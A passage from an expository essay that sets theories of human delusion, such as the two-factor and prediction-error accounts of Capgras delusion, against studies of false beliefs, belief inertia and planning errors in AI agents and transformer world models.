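The last objection is that a person who can't take in new evidence shouldn't be able to learn from the missing response either. He would have to lose the response first, form the belief, and then lose the ability to revise it before anyone had time to argue with him. He should also be unable to learn that the weather has changed. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton partly answer this objection. They describe a failure to accept evidence from outside, through the senses and other people, whereas the missing response arises inside the patient. The order of events would then matter less, but it would still be puzzling that he can learn about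 the weather.

McKay proposes that the second factor is a bias towards "explanatory adequacy". The patient gives too much weight to how well an idea explains the datum and too little to how unlikely the idea was beforehand. When there are two hypotheses, McKay's model replaces each starting probability P with

P − x(P − ½),

where x measures the strength of the bias. If x is 0, the patient follows Bayes' rule. As x approaches 1, both starting probabilities approach ½, and the patient ignores how implausible the idea is. Setting x to just 0.02 raises the stranger's starting probability from 0.00027 to about 0.0103, and the probability after the missing response from 21% to 91%. This small bias makes the idea 38 times more probable before any evidence comes in. It gives the patient almost exactly the 1 in 100 that McKay found unbelievable in a healthy person, but here it is part of the illness.

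This version removes the problem of timing, and it doesn't require the ventromedial patients ever to believe that they are seeing a stranger. But it has more trouble explaining why the delusion lasts. Someone who gives too little weight to what he already believes should also be easy to persuade out of the delusion. If testimony favours the woman being his wife by 100 to 1, McKay's patient should lower his probability that she is a stranger from 91% to about 9%. McKay suggests that faulty prediction-error signals make the missing response seem more important than it is. That might outweigh the testimony, but the worked example doesn't include this effect.

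In *Failure of hypothesis evaluation as a factor in delusional belief*, Coltheart and Davies (2021) use an eight-step model, based on Peirce's work, of how an unexpected observation leads to a new belief. They argue that delusion involves a failure at the seventh step, where the person checks the hypothesis's predictions against the relevant evidence. For example, a stranger shouldn't know how the couple met. If the woman does know, the husband should drop the idea that she is a stranger, but he keeps it.

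McKay's account better explains why someone would adopt such an unlikely belief, while Coltheart and Davies's better explains why he would keep it. A patient could have both faults. In an agent, the two faults should lead to quite different behaviour. An agent with the bias McKay describes would adopt a false premise after one odd result and abandon it after the next. An agent that fails at the seventh step might be slow to adopt a false premise but would then keep it whatever evidence it saw.

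### Why there is only one delusion, and why it returns

If a patient's belief evaluation is faulty, it seems he should believe all sorts of strange things. Coltheart and colleagues answer that his belief evaluation is weakened but still works. Odd ideas occur to everyone, but most of them pass quickly, and even a weak evaluation can reject them. The Capgras patient's response is missing every time he sees his wife, and only a fully working evaluation could keep rejecting the idea this prompts.

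A patient known as AR provides some evidence that the ability is weakened rather than lost. After a stroke paralysed her left arm, she believed that the arm was her mother's. When doctors ran ice water into her left ear during a routine balance test, she agreed that the arm was her own, but two hours later the delusion was back. Brain imaging shows that this procedure activates the right side of the brain, including parts of the frontal lobe. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton infer that it briefly boosted a damaged system for revising beliefs, which would have been impossible if the stroke had destroyed that system. The procedure might also have had other effects, such as changing how the arm felt, so the case doesn't prove that belief evaluation recovered.

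If the ability were lost completely, a patient should develop many unrelated delusions, which Coltheart and colleagues suggest may happen in dementia. More tentatively, they suggest that Capgras patients are usually deluded only about people very close to them because the body normally responds most strongly to those people, which makes the gap between the expected and actual response largest for them.

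The same idea could explain why some delusions come and go. When a patient first says that his wife is an impostor, his family and doctors argue with him, and if they argue well he may give up the belief. Once he does, they stop arguing. But his body still doesn't respond to his wife, so he keeps getting evidence for the delusion, and the belief may return.

Something similar could happen to an agent, although Coltheart and colleagues wrote only about patients. Suppose a user, in conversation, corrects the agent whose notes give the old location of a program's settings, and the agent edits the right file. Later, the software around the agent shortens the conversation, dropping the correction but keeping the note. The agent is then likely to go back to the wrong file. It accepted the correction and then lost it, though an observer might call the belief stubborn.

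Agents with old notes may be even more like patients with anosognosia, who insist that they can move a paralysed arm. These patients have kept an ordinary belief that was true until the stroke, rather than acquiring a strange new one. Coltheart and colleagues suggest that they have lost feeling in the arm, so they get no signal that it failed to move. But they can see it lying still when an examiner asks them to lift it, and this should be enough to change their minds. On the two-factor account, those who still don't change their minds have faulty belief evaluation as well. The agent whose settings file has moved is in much the same position, because it has had no signal of the change. Its belief evaluation is in doubt only if it edits the old file, sees that the program behaves as before, and goes on editing.

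### Corlett's challenge

The case for a second factor in Capgras delusion depends on very few people. Philip Corlett, a neuroscientist who favours the prediction-error account, pointed out in 2019 that there were only four ventromedial patients and that another publication described the same four in more detail. Their bodies failed to respond to psychologically significant things in general, as well as to familiar faces, so they may not share the Capgras patients' first factor. Their brain damage also extended to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where two-factor theorists locate belief evaluation, so they may have the second factor and yet have no delusion.

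McKay replied that two-factor theorists had already answered the point about the patients' responses, and that Corlett had overstated the point about the patients' brain damage.

The point about responses still seems to weaken the third step of the recipe for Capgras delusion. Ellis's Capgras patients did not have a general lack of response, and a man who doesn't respond to anything significant has no special reason to suspect his wife. The ventromedial patients may therefore lack the contrast that makes an impostor a good explanation. The point doesn't affect the evidence from the many people who have a paralysed arm and no delusion about it.

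The point about brain damage mainly threatens the fourth step. Belief evaluation could depend on another region, or on a part of this one that the patients' injuries had spared. Nie (2019), in *Continuing commentary*, notes that Coltheart and colleagues already attribute belief evaluation to a circuit involving several regions.

Corlett also argued that, to show the two factors are independent, the theory's supporters would need to find someone who has Capgras delusion but no problem with perception. Nobody has found such a person, and someone who had the delusion with only one of the factors would refute the theory. McKay compared Corlett's demand to asking for a measles patient who had never been exposed to the measles virus. Nie likewise argues that the theory requires cases of the perceptual problem without the delusion, but not the reverse.

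Corlett also objects that the two-factor theory seems to let information flow only from perception to belief, whereas beliefs also influence perception. Nie answers that the theory allows influence in both directions and could even accept that one brain injury causes both faults. This defence works, but it makes the theory harder to test, since almost any pattern of brain damage would fit it. In software, researchers can introduce one fault and then the other to see what happens, which they can't do with patients.

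### Planning agents that reject impossible goals

Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2025), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, borrow the division between forming beliefs and evaluating them, so the comparison with delusion is their own. They studied small agents that learn a game by trial and error, not language models. Each agent has a generator that proposes targets, which are future situations to aim for. They add an evaluator that judges whether the agent can reach each target. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that the two parts are named after the brain's systems for forming and evaluating beliefs, and defines delusions as obviously false beliefs that an agent can't reject.

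In one game, the player crosses a grid with deadly lava squares, collects a sword and a shield, and then fights a monster. Anyone who reaches the monster without both items loses. The player can't put an item down after picking it up. The generator can therefore propose three types of target:

- a situation the player can reach
- a situation that can't exist in the game, such as a grid with no player on it
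- a real situation that the player can no longer reach, such as being without the sword after picking it up

An agent that can't tell possible situations from impossible ones may plan a route through an impossible one. For example, a player that already has two items may try to reach a situation in which it has neither.

The evaluator learns how many moves the agent would need to reach a target. If s is the current situation, g the target and s′ the situation after the next move, it updates its estimate D by the rule

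D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g).

It sets D(s′, g) to 0 if s′ is the target, and to infinity if the game ends at s′ without the player having reached the target. A square next to the target therefore gets 1 + 0 = 1, the square before that gets 2, and so on. If the target is impossible, no square gets the 0 that the other estimates build on, so the estimates keep growing.

The evaluator gives a probability of reaching the target in each number of moves, up to a limit of 16 in these experiments. Adding the first few probabilities gives the chance of reaching the target within that many moves. If the evaluator gives 0.5 to one move, 0.2 to two and 0.1 to three, the chance of getting there within three moves is 0.8. The agent can reject a target when this chance is very low.

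The choice of training examples mattered. Agents of this kind usually learn by taking a situation they reached and treating it as though it had been the target. This is efficient, but an evaluator trained only on such examples never sees an impossible target and may not recognise one. Zhao and colleagues therefore took half the examples from the same round of the game, a quarter from other rounds of the same task and a quarter from targets produced by the generator. The examples from other rounds help the evaluator learn which real situations are now out of reach, and the generated ones show it situations that can't exist.

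They ran eight sets of experiments, each 20 times. In the sword-and-shield game, about 3% of the generator's targets couldn't exist and about 5% were real but out of reach. One agent, Skipper, trained on 50 grids of 12 by 12 squares for 1.5 million moves, then faced 80 new tasks of varying difficulty. Skipper already had its own way of estimating which targets it could reach, but the estimates contained many mistakes. With the new evaluator, its estimates were more accurate, it chose impossible targets much less often, and it did better on the new tasks.

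Another agent, LEAP, plans a single chain of targets, and one impossible target can make the plan fail. If 8% of targets were impossible and LEAP picked three at random, about 22% of its chains would contain at least one impossible target. The real figure could be higher, because an impossible shortcut can look better than any real route. LEAP failed so often on the larger grids that Zhao and colleagues tested it on 8-by-8 grids instead. The evaluator reduced the number of impossible plans and improved performance both on those grids and in a simpler game.

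A third agent, Dyna, practises on imagined moves. It discarded an imagined result if the evaluator gave it less than a 5% chance of following in one move. This made its estimates of how good each situation was more accurate, and it played better. In the last two sets of experiments, Zhao and colleagues tested the evaluator on targets that covered several neighbouring squares, and its estimates again approached the correct ones.

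Nobody can do experiments like these on patients. The evaluator doesn't change the generator, which can still propose impossible targets, but the agent acts on fewer of them. So in these agents, a false idea does much of its harm because the agent fails to reject it, as the two-factor account would predict. The results don't show that human delusions work the same way, because Zhao and colleagues designed the agents with separate parts for proposing and judging. A language model that checks its own plan usually uses the same network for both jobs, so a fault that produces a bad idea may also affect the check.

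The evaluator also takes the agent's present situation as given. That is safe in these games, because the player can see the whole grid. But the agent that waited for Alex Turner was wrong about its present situation, because it thought Alex had its message. A reply was in fact very unlikely, yet an evaluator that started from the agent's belief would have judged one quite likely and approved the plan to wait.

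## The prediction-error account: evidence given the wrong weight

People and agents judge their situation by combining what they already believed with what they have just observed. If they give either too much weight, they can reach a false belief without overlooking anything. Philip Corlett, Paul Fletcher, Chris Frith and others explain delusions in roughly this way, using prediction errors, the differences between what the brain expected and what it observed. They think a delusion can form when the brain signals an error when it shouldn't, or treats an error as more reliable than it is.

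### Perception as a kind of belief

The two-factor account separates the odd signal from the judgement about it. In *Delusions and prediction error*, Corlett and Fletcher (2015) reject this division. The brain has no direct access to the world, so it has to use past experience to guess what is causing its sensations. Even seeing a face involves such a guess.

On the prediction-error account, the brain is a stack of levels. Lower levels deal with concrete features, such as shapes, and higher levels with more abstract ones, such as whose face it is. At each level the brain compares the incoming signal with a prediction. If the two differ, it may suppress the error or pass it up to a higher level, where it may lead to a new belief. We can call the brain's guesses at lower levels perceptions and those at higher levels beliefs, but the same process produces both.

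On this account, belief evaluation doesn't need a separate system, because a conflict between a guess at one level and expectations at the level above is just another prediction error. Corlett and Fletcher therefore need only one kind of fault to explain delusions, and they think it may be meaningless to ask whether the abnormality is in a patient's experiences or inferences. They don't discuss language models, but the point applies fairly well to them, because a single network both processes an observation and interprets it.

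### How far an observation should move an estimate

The weight that a signal or a prior belief deserves depends on its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. A thermometer whose readings scatter widely has low precision, and a sensible person doesn't change her mind much because of one reading. The rule for updating is

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate),

where the part in brackets is the prediction error and

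K = precision of observation / (precision of observation + precision of old estimate).

Bayes' rule gives exactly this result when the uncertainty about each number follows a bell curve.

Suppose the old estimate is 0, the observation is 10, and the two are equally precise. Then K is 1/2 and the new estimate should be 5. Someone who treats the observation as nine times as precise as the old estimate uses a K of 9/10 and arrives at 9. Someone who treats the old estimate as nine times as precise as the observation uses a K of 1/10 and arrives at 1. Both apply the same rule to the same observation as someone who arrives at 5. Since K depends only on the ratio of the two precisions, you can't tell from a result of 1 whether the person trusted the old estimate too much or the observation too little.

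A wrong weight doesn't make a belief permanent. Each update adds the two precisions, so the person who arrived at 1 now holds that estimate with a precision of 9 + 1 = 10. A second observation of 10 moves the estimate to about 1.8. After nine observations in total it reaches 5, and after 81 it reaches 9. The estimate would stay far from 10 indefinitely only if the person ignored the observations completely or kept drifting back towards the starting point.

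Software can drift back in this way. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a component that stores an agent's opinion as two counts, one for a claim and one against it, and updates them by a similar weighted average. Large initial counts make the agent slow to change its opinion. At each step the component discards 30% of the evidence gathered since the start but keeps the initial counts in full. If an agent starts with one unit for a claim and nine against it, and then receives only full support for the claim, its probability will rise from 10% to just under a third and stay there. If the component discarded nothing, the probability would keep rising toward 100%.

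### Evidence from allergies to imaginary meals

The main evidence for the account comes from people with schizophrenia. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* describes an experiment in which patients with delusions and healthy volunteers learned which foods gave somebody an allergic reaction. Researchers measured activity in a region of the right prefrontal cortex that they had already linked to prediction errors. In the healthy group, this region was much more active when a prediction failed than when it came true, and the difference was smaller in the patients. Corlett and Fletcher report that in all their studies, people with delusions or delusion-like ideas responded too strongly to events that shouldn't have surprised them.

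Another of their experiments shows how this could lead to a false belief. Healthy volunteers first learned that apples caused an allergic reaction, and then that apples and bananas together caused the same reaction. Apples already explained the reaction, so there was nothing to learn about bananas. But some volunteers showed a prediction-error response and came to blame the bananas too. Among 17 people, those who learned more about redundant foods like the bananas also tended to report more magical beliefs (a correlation of 0.5).

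That is a small sample, and the brain signal is open to dispute. Oren Griffiths and colleagues argued that the activity might reflect working memory and that some comparison trials were badly chosen. Corlett and Fletcher replied that the same region responded to surprise in several other tasks, but they accepted that no single comparison isolates prediction error. It is also unclear how far results from schizophrenia apply to a man with brain damage and one strange belief about his wife. Corlett has offered to work with two-factor theorists to give Capgras patients the same learning task.

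### Too much weight or too little

This group of researchers first concentrated on the error signal itself. *Prediction error, ketamine and psychosis* (Corlett, Honey and Fletcher, 2016) added the precision of the signal and of prior expectations, which gave the account several possible routes to a delusion.

*Delusional predictions and explanations* (Parrott, 2019) compares some of these routes, including one from the philosopher Andy Clark. In Clark's account, the missing bodily response in Capgras delusion is a real prediction error. If the brain treats this error as extremely precise, it may drastically revise its beliefs by giving up the belief that the woman is the patient's wife. Patients with ventromedial damage might have the same error but give it an ordinary weight, which would explain why they have no delusion.

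Another philosopher, Jakob Hohwy, proposes nearly the opposite. He suggests that people who expect their senses to be noisy will discount prediction errors, so their beliefs go uncorrected and can become very odd. Parrott thinks this account fits delusions that gradually grow into a system. He quotes a patient who decided that a whole town, and then the whole nation, was playing an elaborate game, and who waited nervously at home for a visit from the President.

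In other cases the weights may be fine but the error signal may be faulty. A person with anosognosia predicts that their paralysed arm will move and, if no error signal follows, believes that it has moved. An error signal with no cause might instead make people's own thoughts surprise them, which could explain why one patient felt that houses were putting ideas into her head.

Parrott counts this flexibility as a strength, since different delusions may well have different causes. But the flexibility also makes the general account hard to refute, because almost any false belief will fit if a theorist can choose afterwards which signal had the wrong weight and whether that weight was too high or too low.

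Like McKay's version, Clark's has trouble explaining why delusions last, since someone who overweights new signals should be easy to talk out of them. *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance* (Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues, 2026) found 74 accounts that touch on why delusions persist, but only two that concentrate on it. Some theorists suggest that a delusion forms while expectations are weak and then becomes a strong expectation itself. Others suggest that patients have weak expectations at the lower levels of the brain and compensate with overly strong ones at the higher levels.

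Corlett and Fletcher add an explanation based on memory. Crabs that have learned to fear a situation will unlearn the fear if experience clearly contradicts it, but a reminder that doesn't contradict it strengthens the memory. Stray prediction errors might similarly strengthen a delusion by repeatedly reminding the patient of it. This would explain why conviction can grow without new evidence, although findings in crabs are only weak evidence about human delusions.

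### Why an impostor?

Parrott has two objections to prediction-error explanations. The first is that they are incomplete. Suppose a man who always takes his holidays in Spain goes to Greece one year, and explains that Spain has become too expensive. That explains why he didn't go to Spain, but not why he chose Greece over Italy or staying at home. Similarly, a very strong error signal might explain why a husband stops believing that the woman is his wife. It doesn't explain why he then concludes that she is an impostor, rather than accepting one of the more ordinary explanations Nie mentions or no explanation at all.

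Theorists can fill this gap by assuming, as the Bayesian treatments of Capgras delusion do, that the husband already gave the impostor idea some probability. Parrott replies that whatever led him to give it that probability is then part of the explanation.

His second objection is that most people wouldn't think of an identical impostor. The brain can't test every possible hypothesis, so something must select a few candidates, and this one would not normally be selected. Patients may fail to filter out absurd candidates, or they may stop looking too early, which leaves a bad candidate with little competition. A very strong error signal may also rule out all the ordinary candidates. But each of these suggestions explains only how the idea could survive once the patient had thought of it. Parrott points out that two-factor theorists face the same problem.

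Supporters have conceded part of this. *Different learning aberrations relate to delusion-like beliefs with different contents* (Rossi-Goldthorpe, Silverstein and colleagues, 2024), which Corlett co-wrote, acknowledges that the account has not explained well why delusions differ in content.

The objection is weaker for many agents. If an agent edits the wrong file because its notes give an old location, we don't need a theory to explain where the idea came from. The objection matters more when the agent produced the false premise itself.

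### A hybrid theory

In 2019 Miyazono and McKay proposed that the two-factor and prediction-error theories describe the same thing at different levels. The two factors are psychological, while prediction errors are part of how the brain works. In their hybrid theory, the first factor is physically an abnormal prediction error, and the second is the brain's overestimate of that error's precision. In the numerical example, the first factor produces a misleading observation of 10, and the second raises K from 1/2 to 9/10.

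The hybrid account explains why the first factor alone might not be enough to cause a delusion, since a person who gave the abnormal error a modest weight could keep the old belief. Corlett doubts that the theories can be reconciled, since he doesn't think perception and belief are separate enough for one to fail without the other.

Miyazono and McKay mention an alternative in an endnote. Coltheart, Menzies and Sutton had suggested that the second factor is a failure to take in evidence against the delusion. A brain would behave like that if it gave too little precision to the errors that arise when the delusion's own predictions fail, such as the surprise when a "stranger" remembers the wedding. In the main hybrid, the brain gives prediction errors too much precision instead, and the difference matters for agents.

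### Agents that see a knife and keep looking for one

Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied language-model agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text. One agent looking for a knife read that there was a knife on the table, then reasoned that it still needed to find one and searched elsewhere. The researchers found that this kind of neglect was common in failed runs, and they wanted to know what the agents believed when it happened.

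They measured belief by adding a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key is in the box, to the record of the run. A language model scores every candidate word before choosing one. The researchers subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes". They then subtracted the same difference measured without the record, since a model may favour one answer whatever has happened. Finally, they reversed the sign if the true answer was "no", so that a positive number always meant a correct belief.

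Suppose that after reading the record, the agent gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 5, a difference of −3. Without the record, the difference is −1. The corrected value is −3 − (−1) = −2, so if the true answer is "yes", the agent leans the wrong way by 2.

To check the method, Wang, Leong and colleagues compared the agents' answers with what the agents wrote in their next piece of reasoning. The two agreed in 96% of cases where the reasoning implied "no" and 92% where it implied "yes". This is good evidence that the questions measure something the agents use, though the answers and the reasoning come from the same model.

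The researchers then collected 100 cases in which an agent had neglected an observation, and asked the question at three points. Before the agent acted, its belief was close to neutral. After it acted but before it saw the result, it held a strong and wrong expectation. Once it saw the result, its belief moved slightly towards the truth but still favoured the wrong answer. The researchers call this "belief inertia".

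The researchers chose these cases because the agents ignored what they saw, so it isn't surprising that the wrong beliefs survived, and the cases don't show how often this happens. It is more informative that the beliefs were so new. The agents formed a strong expectation about the result of an action, then kept it when the result contradicted it. The amount of material in the record doesn't explain this, since 95% of the cases still showed the problem when the researchers cut the record to its last two turns.

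When the researchers added a description of the true state, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed many more of the tasks. So they could plan well enough from a correct premise. They could also take in some kinds of evidence, since a plain description changed their beliefs when the observation had not. But the description may have included useful facts that the observation left out, so correcting the one belief may not account for all of the improvement.

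These agents behaved as though K in the updating rule were too small. The experiment doesn't show whether they trusted their expectations too much or their observations too little. An investigator could find out by showing them equally clear observations about things they had no expectations about. If they ignored those too, the fault would be that they trust observations too little.

### Estimate, verify and update

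To counter the inertia, Wang, Leong and colleagues have the agent keep a short written statement of its beliefs and revise it after every action. The agent writes what it expected to happen, compares this with what it observed, and notes any surprise. It then rewrites the statement and chooses its next action.

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without and with this procedure, in household layouts or other settings that the agents had not seen in training. VirtualHome is another simulated household, and in ScienceWorld agents carry out simple science experiments.

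| Model | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, prompted to reason before each action | 47.6 → 49.8 | 12.8 → 13.6 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained by reinforcement learning | 44.0 → 49.3 | 19.4 → 36.9 | 42.9 → 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8 → 79.1 | 24.8 → 36.0 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

The two small Qwen models, which practised the procedure in training, gained about 10 percentage points on average across all the tests, while DeepSeek, which only received instructions, gained about 3.

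Extra thinking doesn't seem to account for the gains. When DeepSeek reflected on its work several times instead of using the procedure, it wrote more but completed fewer of the ALFWorld tasks (46.3% against 49.8%). A shorter record doesn't fully account for the gains either, since the procedure also beat a method that only summarises the history, by 70.8% to 64.9% on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks.

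It is less clear that the agents really make predictions. The text of the paper says that the agent estimates the outcome before it processes the new observation. But the printed formula amounts to

estimate = model(old belief state, last action, new observation),

so the model has already seen the result that it is supposed to predict. The printed instructions for ALFWorld point the same way, because they ask the agent in a single step what it expected to see and what it actually saw. A real forecast would leave the new observation out. Otherwise the agent can adjust its "expectation" to fit the result, as people do when they say they knew it all along, and the surprise disappears.

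One of the measurements is weak evidence that this happens. In the neglected cases, the agents' beliefs moved towards the truth as soon as they had written the estimate, before the comparison. A forecast made without the new observation would have given them no new information, and their earlier expectations were wrong, so it should not have had this effect. The procedure may therefore work mainly by making the agent write down what it has seen and what follows from it. The procedure would still be useful, but its success would be weaker evidence that agents need a signal of surprise.

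### Errors in opposite directions

The patient in the main hybrid theory gives a signal too much weight, while the household agents give one too little. Lowering the weight of new signals would help the patient but make the agents' error worse. The household experiment therefore can't count as evidence for the hybrid theory's second factor, even though both cases involve a badly weighted prediction error.

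The endnote's alternative and Hohwy's proposal both fit the agents better. The agents also resemble patients with anosognosia more than patients with Capgras delusion. A person who tries to lift a paralysed arm and an agent that has just acted both expect a certain result, and both still believe it happened when it didn't. Neither needs a strange experience to form the false belief. This comparison is an inference, and it is limited because the agents revised their beliefs when the researchers told them the true state, whereas patients with anosognosia deny that they are paralysed.

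A Capgras patient could also make both mistakes, giving too much weight to his missing bodily response and too little to what his friends say. An agent would match him only if it overreacted to one odd result and then ignored good evidence against its conclusion. The household agents were tested only on whether they ignored such evidence, and their false beliefs did not begin with an odd result.

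Other agents give new evidence too much weight. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, had models answer questions with a search tool that sometimes returned the wrong pages. GPT-4o scored 65.8 out of 100 with the right pages and 52.7 with none, but only 2.8 with the wrong ones. Irrelevant pages overrode many answers it could give correctly without searching. Such an agent needs to give its observations less weight, and a procedure that pushed it to update on every page could make the problem worse. Wang, Leong and colleagues warn that their method may become unstable when observations are noisy or ambiguous.

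Models newer than GPT-4o can make the same kind of mistake. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, asked five frontier models to choose chemistry and biology experiments and tracked their beliefs as results came in. A rational agent that expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today, so nobody should be able to predict from its current beliefs which way it will revise them next. But the models' revisions were predictable. They moved their beliefs too far towards each new batch of results, especially the first, even when the researchers removed the chemical names that might have led the models to draw on prior knowledge.

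In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) report evidence on the other side. They planted complete solutions where agents would find them. In one set of everyday digital tasks, the model gpt-oss-120b read about a command that would display the solution in 97.5% of its attempts, but used the command in only 0.5%. This may not be a failure of belief, though, because an agent could believe what it read and still decide that using the solution was cheating or not part of the job.

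These results don't support the claim that agents generally cling to their beliefs, or that they generally believe whatever they read. All of the results fit the statement that an agent "gives evidence the wrong weight", so that statement explains little until someone predicts whether the agent will give the evidence too much weight or too little. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, ask for tests where rival psychiatric theories predict different results. Only three of the 43 machine studies they examined had tried such a test, and none of the three was conclusive.

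Researchers could test this by varying a tool's reliability and telling the agent how reliable it is. If the agent had merely misjudged the tool's precision, it should revise its beliefs more readily once it learned that the tool was nearly always right. If it could not use evidence against its premise at all, this information should make no difference.

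## Whether the fault lies in the premise, the planning or the goal

All three accounts of delusion assume that the person reasons and plans fairly well apart from the false belief. That may not be true of an agent, which can also plan badly from correct facts or pursue the wrong goal.

### Correcting only the belief

The best way to find out whether a false belief is at fault is to correct it without changing the goal or the planner, and see whether the agent then behaves correctly. For the agent that waited for Alex Turner, someone could have paused the run and added the sentence "Your message went to Mike Chen" to its record. If the agent had accepted the correction and still waited, the fault would have been in its planning or its goal.

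The correction must supply only the missing fact. "Your message went to Mike, so write to Alex" also supplies the next step, which even a poor planner could follow. The investigator must also check that the belief changed. If the agent reads the correction but still believes that Alex has the message, the fault is in belief evaluation, and we learn nothing new about its planning from its continued waiting.

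Applied to many tasks, the same method gives a rough estimate of how many failures depend on false beliefs. Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks from its own picture of the situation, and 85 when someone supplies the true picture. False beliefs were then necessary for about 45 of its 60 failures, and the other 15 need a different explanation. Wang, Leong and colleagues' household agents fit this pattern. They did much better once they were told the true state, although that description may have included useful hints.

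### Which goes wrong first

Song and Cai recorded the order in which things went wrong for their agents, but didn't correct the agents' beliefs. They built three simulated environments. In GraphNav, the agent finds its way through rooms whose doors depend on keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it runs software tools that need the results of earlier tools. In StatefulPuzzle, it moves objects between rooms and containers in a fixed order.

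At each step, one call to a language model reads a written record of the situation and chooses an action. Another call then updates the record from what the agent observed. The simulator keeps the true state, so Song and Cai could compare the record with it throughout the run.

The state counted as failed once the agreement between the recorded state and the true state, averaged over the last few steps, fell below one-half. The action counted as failed when the agent first chose something that the true state didn't allow. The table covers failed runs near the difficulty at which success collapsed.

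| Environment | Model | Runs | State failed first | Same step | Action failed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulPuzzle | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| StatefulPuzzle | GPT-4o mini | 67 | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| GraphNav | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 | 72% | 25% | 3% |
| GraphNav | GPT-4o mini | 61 | 71% | 26% | 3% |
| ToolDAG | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| ToolDAG | GPT-4o mini | 73 | 73% | 25% | 2% |

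The median lead was two steps in every row. Average agreement between the record and the truth fell from 79–88% three steps before the first invalid action to 37–46% at the action itself.

Part of this order comes from the design. The agent chooses its actions from the record, so a bad record will sooner or later produce an invalid action, which makes the record likely to fail first. Song and Cai's selection of runs matters too, because they counted only those in which both failures occurred. Their table would therefore leave out an agent that planned badly from an accurate record, taking permitted but useless steps until its time ran out. It would also leave out an agent that chose a forbidden action while its record stayed accurate to the end.

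The design doesn't explain everything, however, because a careless planner could have chosen forbidden actions early, while the record was still accurate, and in these runs that almost never happened. The results therefore support only the conclusion that when these agents both lost track of the situation and broke the rules, they usually lost track first. To show that the inaccurate record caused the invalid actions, someone would need to replace it with the true state partway through a run and see whether the agent recovered.

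Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Song and Cai write that stronger models collapse later, but their measurements don't clearly show this. As they increased the number of things a model had to track, Claude Haiku 4.5 collapsed at about 14, GPT-4o at about 16, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker version of GPT-4o, at about 19. It is hard to predict from these results how today's best models would do.

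### Agents that plan badly

A larger study, *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), suggests that planning often fails. It covers 3,132 runs in which agents used websites, operating systems, databases or simulated robot arms. The agents failed in 1,995 of them, and a language model sorted the failures into seven categories.

One category of error is the false assumption, which an agent treats as true out of habit or general knowledge without checking it. For example, an agent working on an online shop saw "126 records found" on a report page and gave 126 as the total number of customer reviews. Another is the planning error, a wrong, missing or badly ordered step, such as deleting a backup before the data transfer has finished.

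Planning errors made up 65% of the GPT model's failures and 47% of the Claude model's. False assumptions and forgotten instructions together made up only about 2.5% and 4.4%, so planning errors were at least ten times as common as false assumptions for both models.

That comparison makes false beliefs look rarer than they were, because Wang, Bai and colleagues put many of them in other categories. Their "environment" category includes an agent that thought it was on one person's profile page when it was on another's, and an agent that thought a failed command had worked. This category accounted for a third of the Claude model's failures, though it also includes slow pages and other disturbances that involve no false belief. They also labelled failures by their immediate cause, so a failure attributed to a bad plan may have begun with an earlier mistake about the facts.

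The figures warrant some caution. The main text lists the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but some charts list older ones. On a sample of 40 runs, the language model's labels agreed well with one person's (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61).

The robot tasks give the best evidence that planning can fail without a false premise. The agents received the positions of all the blocks and wrote a complete plan before the arms moved. The GPT model succeeded on 93% of the shortest tasks but only 7% of the longest, and about 95% of the failures were planning errors. In one plan, an arm tried to pick up a second cube while still holding the first.

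Even here, the agent may have lost track of what the arm would be holding by that point in the plan, but that is a mistake about an imagined future. Its picture of the present was correct, so there was no false premise to fix. An investigator who assumed that every competent-looking agent with a failed plan had a false premise would look for the fault in the wrong place.

### A good map and the wrong position

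Some systems choose sensible steps without any consistent picture of the world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Each model had to predict the next turn from a starting point, a destination and the turns so far. Nearly all of the predictions were legal turns, and a model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

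Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models had anything like a map. If two routes lead to the same corner and the destination is the same, the same onward directions should be possible from both. The shortest-route model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on this test. Its share of valid routes also fell from 99% to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a random detour, and to 8% when the chance was 10%.

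The shortest-route model seems not to have had a coherent but false map, so there was no single error to correct. By contrast, a driver whose map shows a bridge that has since closed will plan consistent routes, some of which won't work. Telling the driver about the closure fixes all of them at once.

Vafa and colleagues reached a similar verdict on another model, which they had trained on random walks through the city, because the map they reconstructed from its directions contained impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined this model's internal activity and came to a different conclusion. They could identify the current intersection from that activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they tested, and they found that the model also represented most of the streets between them. The model had a good map of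 the city (its world model) but was sometimes wrong about where it was on the map (its belief state).

Beckmann and colleagues then came close to the ideal experiment by strengthening the internal signal for the taxi's true position and leaving the rest of the model alone. The share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, so a mistaken belief about position had caused the error in most of those rides. Success on a hard detour test rose only from 63% to 72%. Either the stronger signal wasn't strong enough there, or the rides that still failed had other problems as well.

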